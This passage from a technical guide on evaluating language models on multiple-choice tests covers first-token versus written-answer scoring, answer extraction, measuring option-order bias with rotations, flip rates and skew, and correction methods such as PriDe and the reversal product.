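The researchers then corrected the first-token scores with PriDe, a method by Zheng and colleagues that estimates a model's label preference and removes it from the probabilities. For Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, the written answers still had less option bias than the corrected scores. Two models are too few to establish 50% as a general threshold. Prefilling the reply with a full cue takes less computation and might also have narrowed the gap.

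Refusals can look like a lack of option bias. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so its written answers were wrong equally often at every letter and showed no option bias there.

Written answers can still depend on the order of the options. The gaps that Li and colleagues found in newer models all come from written replies.

### Newer models and prompts with two questions

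For newer models, the two methods can agree almost completely. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen3 models 240 reading questions that clearly listed the permitted letters. The most probable letter matched the written answer whenever the program could read that answer.

The same study found a serious failure when a prompt contained two questions. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, then asked for a forecast of how many out of 100 readers would answer it correctly, allowing only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. Qwen3 4B began by answering the quoted question, so its most probable first token was an answer letter in 118 of 120 cases.

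The program calculated a forecast by comparing only the five numbers, even though their combined probability was typically around 10⁻¹⁵. These forecasts had an average AUC of 0.49 across the three Qwen3 models. The AUC is the chance that a question the reader got right received a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong, so guessing would give 0.5. Prefilling the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average AUC to 0.62.

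Asking one model to grade another's multiple-choice answers could cause the same problem, because the grading prompt also contains two sets of permitted answers.

### Extracting the choice from a written reply

Letting a model reason before it answers often improves accuracy but makes the answer harder for a program to find. For example, the model might write, "Option A is tempting because gallium melts just below 30 °C. But mercury is already liquid at 20 °C, so the answer is B, not A."

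| Extraction rule | Recorded answer |
|---|---|
| first option letter in the reply | A |
| letter after "answer is" | B |
| last option letter in the reply | A |
| letter after "Answer:" | none |

*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) applied five such rules to five reasoning models and found that scores depended significantly on the rule. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) used three rules to score the same set of Qwen3 8B replies to 1,319 school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 90.4% when the rule took the last number, 87.9% when it took the number after a required marker, and 54.6% when it searched for loose phrases and equals signs. These problems have numerical answers instead of options, so the size of the effect may not carry over to multiple choice.

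A trained classifier can handle more varied replies than a fixed rule. *My Answer is C* compared several extractors with human readings of replies to opinion questions.

| Extractor | Agreement with human readers |
|---|---|
| string matching | 55% |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 35% |
| Mistral 7B, four examples | 72% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on 80 labelled replies | 96% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% |

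Labelling 80 replies takes little time, but a classifier may do worse on models that phrase their answers differently from the ones it was trained on.

An extractor can't find an answer if the reply ends before the model reaches one. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of models' environmental decisions, tight limits on reply length left about 95% of the replies from two reasoning models without a readable choice. Using the probabilities of the options instead only partly solved the problem. The researchers then let the models finish reasoning and asked for the choice in a second, strictly formatted step, which gave a valid answer 96–100% of the time.

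An extractor can also create a false difference in ability between two models that follow the answer format at different rates. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) therefore accepts only explicit answers and applies the same rules to both models. It compares two models only if the extractor can read at least half of each model's replies and the two rates are within 20 percentage points of each other. A tester can adopt the same check by reporting the share of unreadable replies separately from the share of wrong answers.

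### Dashes, full answers and sentence similarity

A model that writes only a letter can still have a label preference. The protocol of Nowak and colleagues removes the letters from both the list and the answer. For the question about metals, the end of the prompt would look like this:

```
Question: Which of these metals is liquid at 20 °C?
Options:
- gallium
- mercury
- tin
- zinc
Answer: Let's think step by step.
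```

The protocol has five steps:

1. The tester puts the same dash in front of every option.
2. The instruction asks the model to reason, then to finish with "the answer is" and the exact text of its chosen option.
3. A program takes the text after the last "answer is". If it finds none, it tries "Answer:", then looks for the exact text of an option, and finally takes the last sentence of the reply.
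4. A small embedding model turns the extracted text and each option into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
5. The program records the option whose numbers are most similar to those of the extracted text.

Nowak and colleagues measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two such lists, u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine similarity between the lists of numbers that represent two texts is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, as they do for identical texts. If the model wrote "quicksilver", an old name for mercury, the program should still find that "mercury" is the closest option, whereas cloze scoring doesn't allow for such differences in wording.

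### Answers copied from the example questions

Solved examples can reveal more than the format of the answer. Nowak and colleagues show how much with 1,000 questions made of random words, on which guessing gets 25% right. Each question has five to 20 words, and each option has one to six.

The table gives each model's score, averaged over the four possible positions of the correct answer. In each case, the correct answer has the same position in the solved examples as in the test question.

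| Accuracy on random words | Letters, model answers with a letter | Dashes, model writes the option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.4% | 54.0% |
| Nemotron Cascade 8B | 95.2% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 81.1% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.4% | 26.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 40.3% | 30.4% |

GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning mentioned the earlier answers. Qwen3 8B also scored well above chance, but its reasoning never mentioned them, so reading a model's reasoning won't always reveal the copying. Scores fell more when the model had to write out the option than when dashes replaced the letters.

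The paper contradicts itself about the control run, which left the options in their original order. All models score near 25% in the text, but the lettered scores in the table range from 34.4% to 99.4%. A score of 99.4% would be practically impossible if the correct answers had followed no pattern, so the control can't show how much of the copying came from the examples.

Other experiments also suggest that examples can steer the answer. *My Answer is C* gave Llama 2 70B a template that ended in "Answer: C" before asking opinion questions. The first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt asked for a letter without an example. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

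Li and colleagues found a similar problem on MMLU. With five examples, the gap between Qwen3 1.7B's best and worst letters grew from 15.3 to 56.9 points. The researchers suggest that the correct answers in the examples may have been spread unevenly across the letters. When the examples also showed step-by-step reasoning, the gap was 5.5 points. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, with a gap of 2.2 points after plain examples and 8.1 after examples with reasoning.

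Testers can spread the correct answers in their examples across the labels, as *OLMES* does. They can also run a few hundred questions with no examples, or with the example answers moved to other labels, and check whether the model's choices change with the examples.

### Thirteen models on five tests

Nowak and colleagues compared their protocol with lettered answers on 13 open models of up to about 30 billion parameters. Each model took every test in the original order, then once with the correct answers in each possible position. The variance ratio is the variance of these scores with dashes divided by the variance with letters, so a value below 1 means the scores were more stable with dashes. The accuracy averages are calculated from the paper's results for the original order.

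| Test | Accuracy, letters | Accuracy, dashes | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.5% | 74.0% | 0.11 |
| ARC | 89.1% | 88.4% | 0.33 |
| INCLUDE, exams in four European languages | 64.1% | 64.0% | 0.23 |
| GPQA | 38.6% | 36.1% | 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.4% | 52.9% | 0.99 |

The overall variance ratio of 0.33, a threefold reduction, partly reflects the design of the experiment. On every test except GPQA, the researchers moved the correct answers in the examples along with those in the test questions, which gave models that answer with letters a pattern to copy. When they repeated CommonsenseQA without changing the examples, the ratio rose from 0.11 to about 0.33. The overall reduction would probably be less than threefold on ordinary tests, whose examples follow no such pattern.

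The protocol doesn't remove position preference, which may explain why the protocol made no difference on MMLU-Pro, where the lists of options are longer. With dashes, the models averaged 52.9% in the original order but 46.0% across the runs that moved the correct answer.

The average loss of accuracy is small, but some models lose much more. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 46.7% to 36.4% on GPQA, and Nemotron 3 Nano fell from 61.6% to 53.3% on MMLU-Pro. Nemotron 3 Nano gained almost nine points on CommonsenseQA, so changing the method can also change how models rank.

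### What the protocol costs

Some of the losses may come from errors in extracting answers from the replies. On MMLU-Pro, the first extraction rule worked for over 95% of most models' replies, but for only 73% of those from a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Qwen3 8B. For 17% of that model's replies, the program fell back on the last sentence. Nowak and colleagues traced most of these failures to formatting problems such as missing spaces.

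Matching by similarity is also risky when options are nearly alike. "The pressure doubles" and "The pressure does not double" share most of their words, and an embedding model may give them similar vectors. An exact copy of either would still match correctly, but a paraphrase might not. Changing the embedding model or the similarity formula made little difference on CommonsenseQA, but this is not a hard test because its options are mostly short and distinct. A tester can reduce the risk by looking for an exact match first and reading a sample of the answers that don't have one.

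The added computing time is small if the model would have written out its reasoning anyway. For Gemma 3 12B on CommonsenseQA, the whole run took 3% longer than with letters. First-token scoring still takes much less computing time than either.

A written answer also shows only which option the model chose, not how probable the others were. The tester can estimate these probabilities by sampling many replies, but this is expensive and imprecise. If a model names B in 60 of 100 replies, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. Some commercial providers return probabilities for a limited number of tokens. For GPT-4o, OpenAI returned the 20 most probable tokens, and *MORABLES* found the option labels consistently among them.

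### When to use each method

Before relying on first-token scoring for a chat model, a tester should collect both the first-token and written answers to a few hundred questions and calculate the mismatch rate. If the rate is high, reading some of the mismatched replies will show whether the cause is a preamble, a refusal or a faulty extractor.

| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| base model that doesn't follow instructions reliably | first token |
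| calibration, or a search for small preferences | first token after a prefilled cue, if the mismatch rate is low |
| model that reasons before it answers | written letter in a fixed format, with enough room to finish |
| questions that the model may refuse | written answer, with refusals counted separately |
| suspected label preference, with clearly different options | dashes and the full text of the option |
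| options that differ by a number or a "not" | written letter |
| comparison with a published score | the method behind that score |

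## Measuring how far labels and order change the answers

In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, reversing the options on 1,700 questions changed 42% of AutoTrust-JEV-9B's answers but raised its score by only three questions. The model got 170 questions right that it had previously missed and missed 167 that it had previously got right. Another 377 answers moved from one wrong option to another. To measure option bias, a tester has to ask each question in several orders and compare the answers question by question.

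### Asking each question in every rotation

In a cyclic rotation, each option moves down one place, except the last, which moves to the top, while the labels stay where they are. A question with four options has four rotations, counting the original order, and across them each option appears once in each position.

| Rotation | The list as printed | Letter chosen by a model that always picks mercury | Metal chosen by a model that always answers A |
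|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A. gallium, B. mercury, C. tin, D. zinc | B | gallium |
| 1 | A. zinc, B. gallium, C. mercury, D. tin | C | zinc |
| 2 | A. tin, B. zinc, C. gallium, D. mercury | D | tin |
| 3 | A. mercury, B. tin, C. zinc, D. gallium | A | mercury |

The program has to record which option the model chose, not just which letter. The tester can then calculate three figures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of correct answers over all questions and rotations.
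- **The flip rate** is the share of questions on which the model does not choose the same option in every rotation.
- **The positional skew** shows how unevenly the answers to the flipping questions fall on the letters. It is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of those answers.

Only accuracy requires an answer key.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give an example of a flip by Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. Asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, the model answered A in all four rotations of the options. It was wrong when A was electrical, solar or light energy. It was right in the original order, where A was heat, so an ordinary test using only that order would have marked it correct.

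### Why one bias score can hide two behaviours

A common way to summarise option bias is to count how often a model chose each letter over all questions and rotations, then take the standard deviation of the letters' shares. Ok and his co-authors call this the pooled standard deviation and prove that

pooled standard deviation = flip rate × positional skew

The proof is short. A question that doesn't flip puts exactly one answer on every letter, as the mercury column shows. If F is the flip rate, K the number of options and g the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on a given letter, then

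letter's share of all answers = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g

Subtracting 1/K, the even share, from both sides gives

letter's share of all answers − 1/K = F × (g − 1/K)

Each letter's distance from an even share is therefore F times its distance among the flipping questions alone. The standard deviation is calculated from these distances, so it is also F times its value among those questions.

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions in all four rotations of the options, and its answers to 40 of them change with the rotation. Across those 40 questions, it picks A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%.

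| Number of answers | A | B | C | D | Standard deviation of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 questions that don't flip | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 questions that flip | 64 | 48 | 32 | 16 | 0.112 |
| All 100 questions | 124 | 108 | 92 | 76 | 0.045 |

The skew is √((0.15² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.15²) / 4) = 0.112, and 0.40 × 0.112 = 0.045.

Models that behave very differently can produce the same letter counts. All three models below choose A 124 times, B 108 times, C 92 times and D 76 times.

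| Flip rate | Flipping questions' answers on A, B, C, D | Positional skew | Pooled standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32.5%, 27.5%, 22.5%, 17.5% | 0.056 | 0.045 |
| 40% | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.112 | 0.045 |
| 25% | 49%, 33%, 17%, 1% | 0.179 | 0.045 |

The first model changes its answer on most questions but only slightly favors some letters over others. The last model keeps the same answer on three quarters of the questions and almost never chooses D on the rest. The two models may need different corrections, since some mainly lower the skew and others mainly lower the flip rate.

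Ok and colleagues found this in real models too. Qwen2.5 72B Instruct on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B on the logic test LogiQA had nearly the same pooled figure, but one flipped more often and the other's flips were more skewed. When they compared base models with their further-trained versions, the pooled figure and the flip rate moved in opposite directions in 30% of comparisons, or 16% if only clear changes count. The further-trained versions usually flipped less, but their remaining flips could be more skewed.

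### RStd, the spread of accuracy across letters

Zheng and colleagues compute a model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is A, B and so on. Their measure, RStd, is the standard deviation of those accuracies. They chose this over counting how often the model picks each letter because a test may place its correct answers unevenly. If A is correct on 40% of questions, a perfect model will choose A 40% of the time.

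Rotation solves the problem with counting, because every correct answer appears once at every letter. It also lets the tester split RStd in a similar way. If h is the accuracy on the flipping questions when the correct option is at a given letter, then

accuracy at that letter = share of questions always answered correctly + F × h

The first term is the same for every letter, so RStd equals the flip rate times the standard deviation of h. Like the pooled figure, RStd can be high because many answers flip or because the flips are lopsided.

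RStd and the pooled figure can still give different results. Suppose the correct answer to a question is mercury, and a model answers gallium, mercury, gallium and mercury in the four rotations, choosing letters A, C, C and A. It is right only when mercury is at A or C. Another model answers gallium, zinc, gallium and zinc, choosing A, A, C and C, and is always wrong. Both models choose A twice and C twice, so this question adds the same amount to their skew, but only the first model's accuracy depends on the correct answer's letter.

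### What the flip rate and the skew track

Ok and his co-authors measured both factors in 41 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 tests with two, four or ten options. They used first-token scoring after the partial cue "Answer:". Across all model–test pairs, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The skew correlated much more weakly with accuracy, at −0.33.

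Part of the link between flips and accuracy is arithmetic. A question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its K answers, so

flip rate ≤ K × (1 − accuracy)

With four options and 90% accuracy, at most 40% of questions can flip. This limit could explain the whole relationship on two-option tests. The limit disappears on four-option tests when accuracy is 75% or lower, yet the correlation there was still −0.88.

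Flips were also more common on questions where the model's two most probable letters had similar probabilities in the original order. When one question that flipped and one that didn't are picked at random, the one that flipped has the smaller gap about 85% of the time. This supports Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's explanation that order matters when a model is unsure between its top options, but it doesn't prove that uncertainty causes the flips. A low flip rate also doesn't prove that a model knows the answers, because a model that always chooses the same wrong option never flips.

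Models with a stronger letter preference, estimated from 5% of the questions, had a larger skew on the other questions. Answers that flipped fell mostly on the letters that the estimate favoured. Removing the estimated preference from the probabilities reduced the skew by about a third and left the flip rate nearly unchanged, while shuffling the preference values among the letters before removing them increased the skew. Because A always comes first in these rotations, the estimated preference may be for the letter, the position or both.

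### Answers after reasoning and answers from closed models

The skew still matters when models reason before answering. The pooled figure is a product of two factors, so the variation in its logarithm across models can be divided between those factors and their overlap. On the same models and tests, the skew accounted for 30% of this variation after step-by-step reasoning and 21% with first-token scoring. These shares help explain why models differ, but they don't show whether reasoning reduces bias.

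Reasoning made the answers of one recent model, Qwen3.5 9B, less stable. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) swapped the first two of three options on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. The model changed 40–67% of its answers with reasoning on and 18–27% with it off, depending on the category. The researchers attribute the instability to the reasoning, but reasoning doesn't always make answers this unstable, since GPT-OSS-20B also reasons and changed only 2.5–6.4%. Li and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts usually narrowed the accuracy gap between letters.

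Another problem is that closed models can answer the same prompt differently each time. Ok and colleagues gave three of them 535 MMLU questions in all four rotations and asked for one letter. They sent the original order twice.

| | Flip rate, four rotations | Answers that differ, same order twice | Answers that differ, two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
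| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna changed 16.8% of its answers even when the prompt stayed the same, so reordering alone doesn't explain its high flip rate. Still, it was the only one of the three models for which reordering clearly changed more answers than repetition did. None of the three showed a clear positional skew. The fair comparison is between the last two columns, because answers are more likely to differ across four calls than across two.

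A tester should therefore repeat at least one order. This applies to open models too, because running questions in different batches can slightly change the probabilities. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues reran their test with the questions shuffled into different batches, 0.5% of answers changed overall, and up to 4.2% changed for a model with 0.8 billion parameters.

### Which orders to use

Testing a four-option question in only its four rotations misses some cases where the answer depends on order. On the models and tests that Ok and his co-authors ran in all 24 orders, the answer changed on 47% of questions across all orders and on 38% across the four rotations. Ranking the results by either rate gave almost the same order, so rotations are good enough for comparing models.

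Four random orders are a worse choice because some options then appear at A more often than others. Even stable answers can then fall unevenly on the letters, and the product rule was typically off by about a sixth. The rule also fails if the tester balances only the position of the correct answer. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, swapping the correct answer with whichever option was at A, B, C or D. This shows how accuracy depends on the correct answer's letter, and some models did worse when it was D, but the wrong options remain unevenly placed.

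A weakness of rotations is that they mostly keep the same options next to each other. Gallium is directly above mercury in three of the four. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) instead uses the orders 1234, 2413, 4321 and 3142. Every option still appears once in every position, so the product rule holds, and every option also directly follows each of the others exactly once.

Flip rates are comparable only between tests with the same number of options. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), the share of answers that changed between two orders of the options rose from 4.7% with two options to 17.0% with 20. The tests should also use the same questions, because ambiguous questions keep the flip rate above zero (*Maya a1*, 2026).

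### A crossed test of cue, labels and order

If a tester changes the cue from "Answer:" to "The correct option is:" and also switches the option labels from letters to numbers, either change could explain a difference in the results. A crossed test separates their effects by combining every cue with every label style and every rotation of the options. Three cues, two label styles and four rotations make 24 queries per question, or 12,000 for 500 questions.

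The tester calculates the flip rate separately for each combination of cue and label style, across its four rotations. If the tester pooled the cues, they would count changes caused by the cue as effects of order. The following results are invented to show what the tester might find.

| Flip rate | Letters | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 38% | 30% |
| "Answer:" | 36% | 28% |
| "The correct option is:" | 22% | 27% |

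In the full table, the full cue lowers the flip rate by 16 points with letters but by only 3 with numbers. Switching from letters to numbers lowers the flip rate without a cue but raises it with the full cue, so the effect of each change depends on the other. Someone who tested only letters without a cue and numbers with the full cue would see a drop of 11 points and might attribute it to the cue alone. The tester should make the same table for accuracy, skew and the valid-answer rate.

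This design doesn't separate the effect of letters from the effect of positions. To separate them, the tester can add a condition with the letters printed from D to A, which adds 12 queries per question. Mozo Quesada and colleagues made a similar comparison on models built to choose from a list instead of writing text. Exchanging two letters changed 7.5% of Clef's answers and exchanging two options changed 9.5%, so the changes came mostly from the letters. For Laya, the figures were 8.7% and 28.8%, which suggests that position mattered more.

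The number of prompts grows quickly when a test combines every variation. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) combines five versions of each of four prompt parts, which makes 625 prompts per question. Rosenthal and colleagues tested 48 formats in every rotation, which required 6.8 million queries and an estimated 2,264 hours of computing. A few hundred randomly chosen questions are usually a better start than the full set of questions.

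Everything else has to stay the same across the combinations:

- the question, the option texts and the punctuation around the labels
- the solved examples, including the positions of their correct answers
- the scoring method, the sampling settings and the limit on reply length
- the exact version of the model and, where possible, the batch size

When the labels change, the instruction must name the new ones, the solved examples must use them, and the program must score the matching tokens. A low valid-answer rate in one combination often means one of these is wrong. Sending the queries in random order keeps an update to a provider's software from affecting only one cue.

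A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks its tokens. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can shift its average score. Testers can avoid the sampling noise without changing the temperature by using first-token probabilities.

### Calculating uncertainty when questions recur

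Each question supplies 24 of the crossed test's 12,000 answers, so the answers are not independent. Miller found that treating related questions as groups could make standard errors more than three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical testing software reports standard errors 40–60% too small.

The simplest solution is to reduce each question to one number per combination. For accuracy, this is the average over the four rotations. For the flip rate, it is 1 if the question flips and 0 if it doesn't. Then

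standard error = standard deviation of these numbers / √(number of questions)

In the example with 40 flips among 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 50%. Dividing by the 400 answers instead of the 100 questions would wrongly halve the standard error.

To compare two combinations, the tester subtracts one number from the other for each question and applies the same formula to the differences. Suppose adding the full cue to lettered options stops 100 of 500 questions from flipping and makes 20 others start flipping. The flip rate falls by 16 points, with a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 2.9 if the two sets of answers were treated as unrelated. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes analyses that extend this pairing to more than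 two combinations.

The uncertainty in the skew has no equally simple formula, so a bootstrap is more practical. The program draws 500 questions at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keeps all 24 answers to each. It recalculates the skew, repeats this 1,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can resample whole groups of answers in this way.

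Small skews need careful interpretation because the skew is a standard deviation, which can't be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. With 40 flipping questions and no real preference, a skew of about 0.03 to 0.07 would be normal, depending on how often a question gets the same letter in every rotation. The 0.112 in the worked example is above that range, but it would be normal with only ten flipping questions.

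The six combinations of cue and label style give 15 pairwise comparisons, so one of them may well look significant by chance. Holm's correction, which *evalci* also provides, multiplies the smallest p-value by 15, the next by 14 and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant.

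## Correcting for option bias

Asking a model to be fair does not remove its option bias. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and asked it to consider them "fairly and without bias". The spread in accuracy between letters rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 points on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on ARC-Challenge. The corrections with better evidence adjust the probabilities of the letters or combine the model's answers to the same question with the options in different orders.

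### PriDe

PriDe, the method Zheng and colleagues proposed, estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides that preference out. It rests on a simple model of where a letter's probability comes from:

P(letter) = preference for the letter × belief in the option at that letter / Z

Z is the constant that makes the letter probabilities sum to 1. The method assumes that the model's belief in an option doesn't depend on the option's position, and that its preference for a letter doesn't depend on which option the letter labels. The preference for A includes any preference for the first position, so the tester doesn't have to separate the two.

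1. The tester picks a random sample of the questions, such as 5%, and runs each one in every rotation.
2. For each sampled question, a program takes the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities over the rotations and rescales the results to sum to 1.
3. It averages these figures over the sample, which gives one estimated preference per letter.
4. It runs every other question once, divides each letter's probability by the preference for that letter, and takes the letter with the highest result.

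The second step works because each option appears once at every letter, so every letter gets the same total belief and only the preference can make the means differ. Suppose a model's belief is 60% for mercury and 40% for gallium, and its preference is 60% for A and 40% for B. With gallium at A, the letters tie at 50%. With mercury at A, A gets 69.2% and B gets 30.8%. The geometric means are √(0.5 × 0.692) = 0.588 for A and √(0.5 × 0.308) = 0.392 for B, which rescale to exactly the 60% and 40% of the preference.

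Here is the fourth step for a question with four options.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed probability | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Estimated preference | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Observed / preference | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The answer changes from A to B because the model gave A its usual probability but gave B 1.4 times its usual probability.

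With a 5% sample and four options, PriDe takes an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 runs per question. The sampled questions have already been run in every rotation, so PriDe answers them by averaging each option's probability over the rotations. The table shows the average changes for 20 models on ARC-Challenge.

| Method | Runs per question | Spread between letters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
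| PriDe, 5% sample | 1.15 | −5.6 points | +1.3 points |
| PriDe, 40% sample | 2.2 | −7.3 points | +2.9 points |
| PriDe, 80% sample | 3.4 | −8.5 points | +4.9 points |
| Averaging every question over its rotations | 4 | −8.6 points | +5.7 points |

A larger sample helps mostly because more questions get the full averaging. The estimated preferences themselves were stable for samples between 2% and 20%.

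PriDe can also increase the bias of a model that had little to begin with. It raised Llama 2 70B's spread from 2.3 to 5.2 points on ARC-Challenge and from 4.1 to 5.7 on MMLU. One cause could be that PriDe corrects every question for the same average preference, although the real preference may vary between questions. A tester should therefore measure the bias again after correcting it.

Preferences estimated on one subject area also reduced the bias in others. Accuracy could drop slightly when the areas were very different, as when Zheng and colleagues applied preferences from MMLU's science or humanities questions to ARC-Challenge. They recommend estimating the preferences again when the type of question changes.

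### Batch calibration

Batch calibration also divides by an estimated preference, but estimates it with an ordinary average. The variant that Ok and colleagues tested averages each letter's probability over all rotations of the sampled questions. For the model that favours A by 60 to 40, this gives (0.5 + 0.692) / 2, or 59.6%, almost the same as PriDe's estimate. The original method, by Zhou and colleagues, works on log scores and averages over the whole batch of test questions.

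PriDe and this variant work without an answer key, but they do need the rotations. If the options appeared in only one order, an uneven spread of correct answers over the letters would look like a preference for certain letters, and dividing by that apparent preference would penalise the letter that is correct most often.

Wei and colleagues used a cruder estimate, the share of about 200 trial questions on which the model chose each letter. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the option texts in reverse order as the second layout, dividing by these shares raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points on four tests and by 4.3 on Winogrande. The gain of 9.6 points on MathQA, which has five options, only brought accuracy from 12.8%, below the 20% expected from guessing, to 22.4%. The method also fails when a model never chooses one of the letters, because it would require dividing by zero. Llama 2 7B, for example,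 never chose D on ARC-Challenge.

### Averaging or voting over all rotations

A tester who can run each question once per option can use every rotation of the options and combine the results by averaging or voting. Averaging adds up each option's probabilities over the rotations and picks the option with the highest total. Voting picks the option the model chose most often, with a fixed rule for ties.

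The two can disagree, as in this invented case.

| Rotation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 52% | 50% | 51% | 10% | 41% | 3 |
| Mercury | 45% | 45% | 45% | 85% | 55% | 1 |

Voting picks gallium, which won narrowly three times. Averaging picks mercury because of its large lead in the last rotation.

Averaging over rotations changes far more answers than PriDe does. For Llama 30B on MMLU, PriDe changed 11.8% of the answers, and averaging changed 24.6%. Of the answers that PriDe changed, 31% went from wrong to right and 25% from right to wrong. For averaging, the figures were 41% and 24%. Averaging sometimes overturned answers the model had given with high confidence, and it made the probabilities more even. A tester who studies calibration should therefore not mix averaged and single-run probabilities.

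Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options* that a majority vote over all possible orders of the options raised the accuracy of all four models tested on ARC-Challenge. But the flip rate after a vote doesn't measure the model's stability, because the vote returns one option per question and the rate is therefore always zero. A vote over four rotations may also differ from a vote over four other orders. Ok and colleagues found that about one in ten answers that were stable across the rotations flipped in another balanced set of four orders.

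### The reversal product

Wei and colleagues proposed a way to combine orders that takes fewer runs. The tester runs each question with its options in the given order and in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and picks the option with the largest product. This takes two runs per question, however many options there are.

The question about metals shows which letter preferences the product can and can't cancel. The model again gives mercury slightly more weight than gallium, 40 to 36, with 5 for tin and 4 for zinc. Reversing the order moves gallium from A to D and mercury from B to C. In the first row below, the preference falls steadily from A to D, multiplying the letters' weights by 1.73, 1.44, 1.2 and 1. In the second, the model favours the outer letters, with factors of 1.2, 1, 1 and 1.2. The probabilities are shares of the total on the four letters.

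| Preference | Gallium, original × reversed | Mercury, original × reversed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift from A to D | 47.9% × 36.7% = 17.6% | 44.4% × 48.9% = 21.7% | mercury |
| Outer letters | 46.5% × 46.5% = 21.6% | 43.0% × 43.0% = 18.5% | gallium |

Across the two orders, each option gets the factors for either A and D or B and C. With the steady drift, both pairs multiply to 1.73, so the preference cancels. With the preference for outer letters, A and D multiply to 1.44 but B and C multiply to 1, so gallium keeps its advantage in both orders and the model still answers incorrectly.

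A preference for A alone is a mixture of these two cases, so the product cancels part of it and spreads the rest evenly over A and D. In the four-option results of Ok and colleagues, about half of a model's letter preference remained on average, as measured by its standard deviation. With two options, the product cancels any fixed letter preference because each option appears once as A and once as B.

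Ok and colleagues checked this by adding artificial preferences to models' MMLU scores. Neither a preference that shifted gradually from the first letter to the last nor one that alternated between letters changed any of the reversal product's answers. But the reversal product removed almost none of a preference for the outer letters. PriDe largely removed every preference they tried, while batch calibration only partly removed the one for the outer letters.

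The reversal product raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on all six of Wei's tests, by 2.3 to 4.6 points when the option texts were reversed. Frequency calibration was clearly better only on MathQA, where the model's accuracy was close to chance.

### What each correction changes

Ok and colleagues compared the corrections on the same stored probabilities, using tests with four or ten options. They estimated the preferences on 5% of the questions and applied each correction to all rotations of the rest, so that they could still count flips. The first two columns of the table give the geometric mean changes over all pairs of model and test. The third gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst letter for the correct answer, and the fourth gives the share of model pairs whose ranking depends on the rotation.

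| Correction | Flip rate | Skew | Gap between letters | Rank changes | Accuracy | Consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Batch calibration | −3% | −39% | 8.2 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
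| PriDe, then reversal | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |
| Batch, then reversal | −43% | −46% | 4.6 points | 10.5% | +2.9 points | +6.8 points |
| PriDe, then batch | −1% | −42% | 7.7 points | 15.8% | +0.5 points | +0.4 points |

PriDe and the reversal product both lowered RStd, the spread of accuracy across letters, from 6.4 to 3.6 points. RStd alone therefore doesn't distinguish them, but only the reversal product made the answers noticeably more stable. PriDe stopped 3.5% of questions from flipping and made another 2.7% start flipping. The reversal product stopped 15.9% and made 0.9% start.

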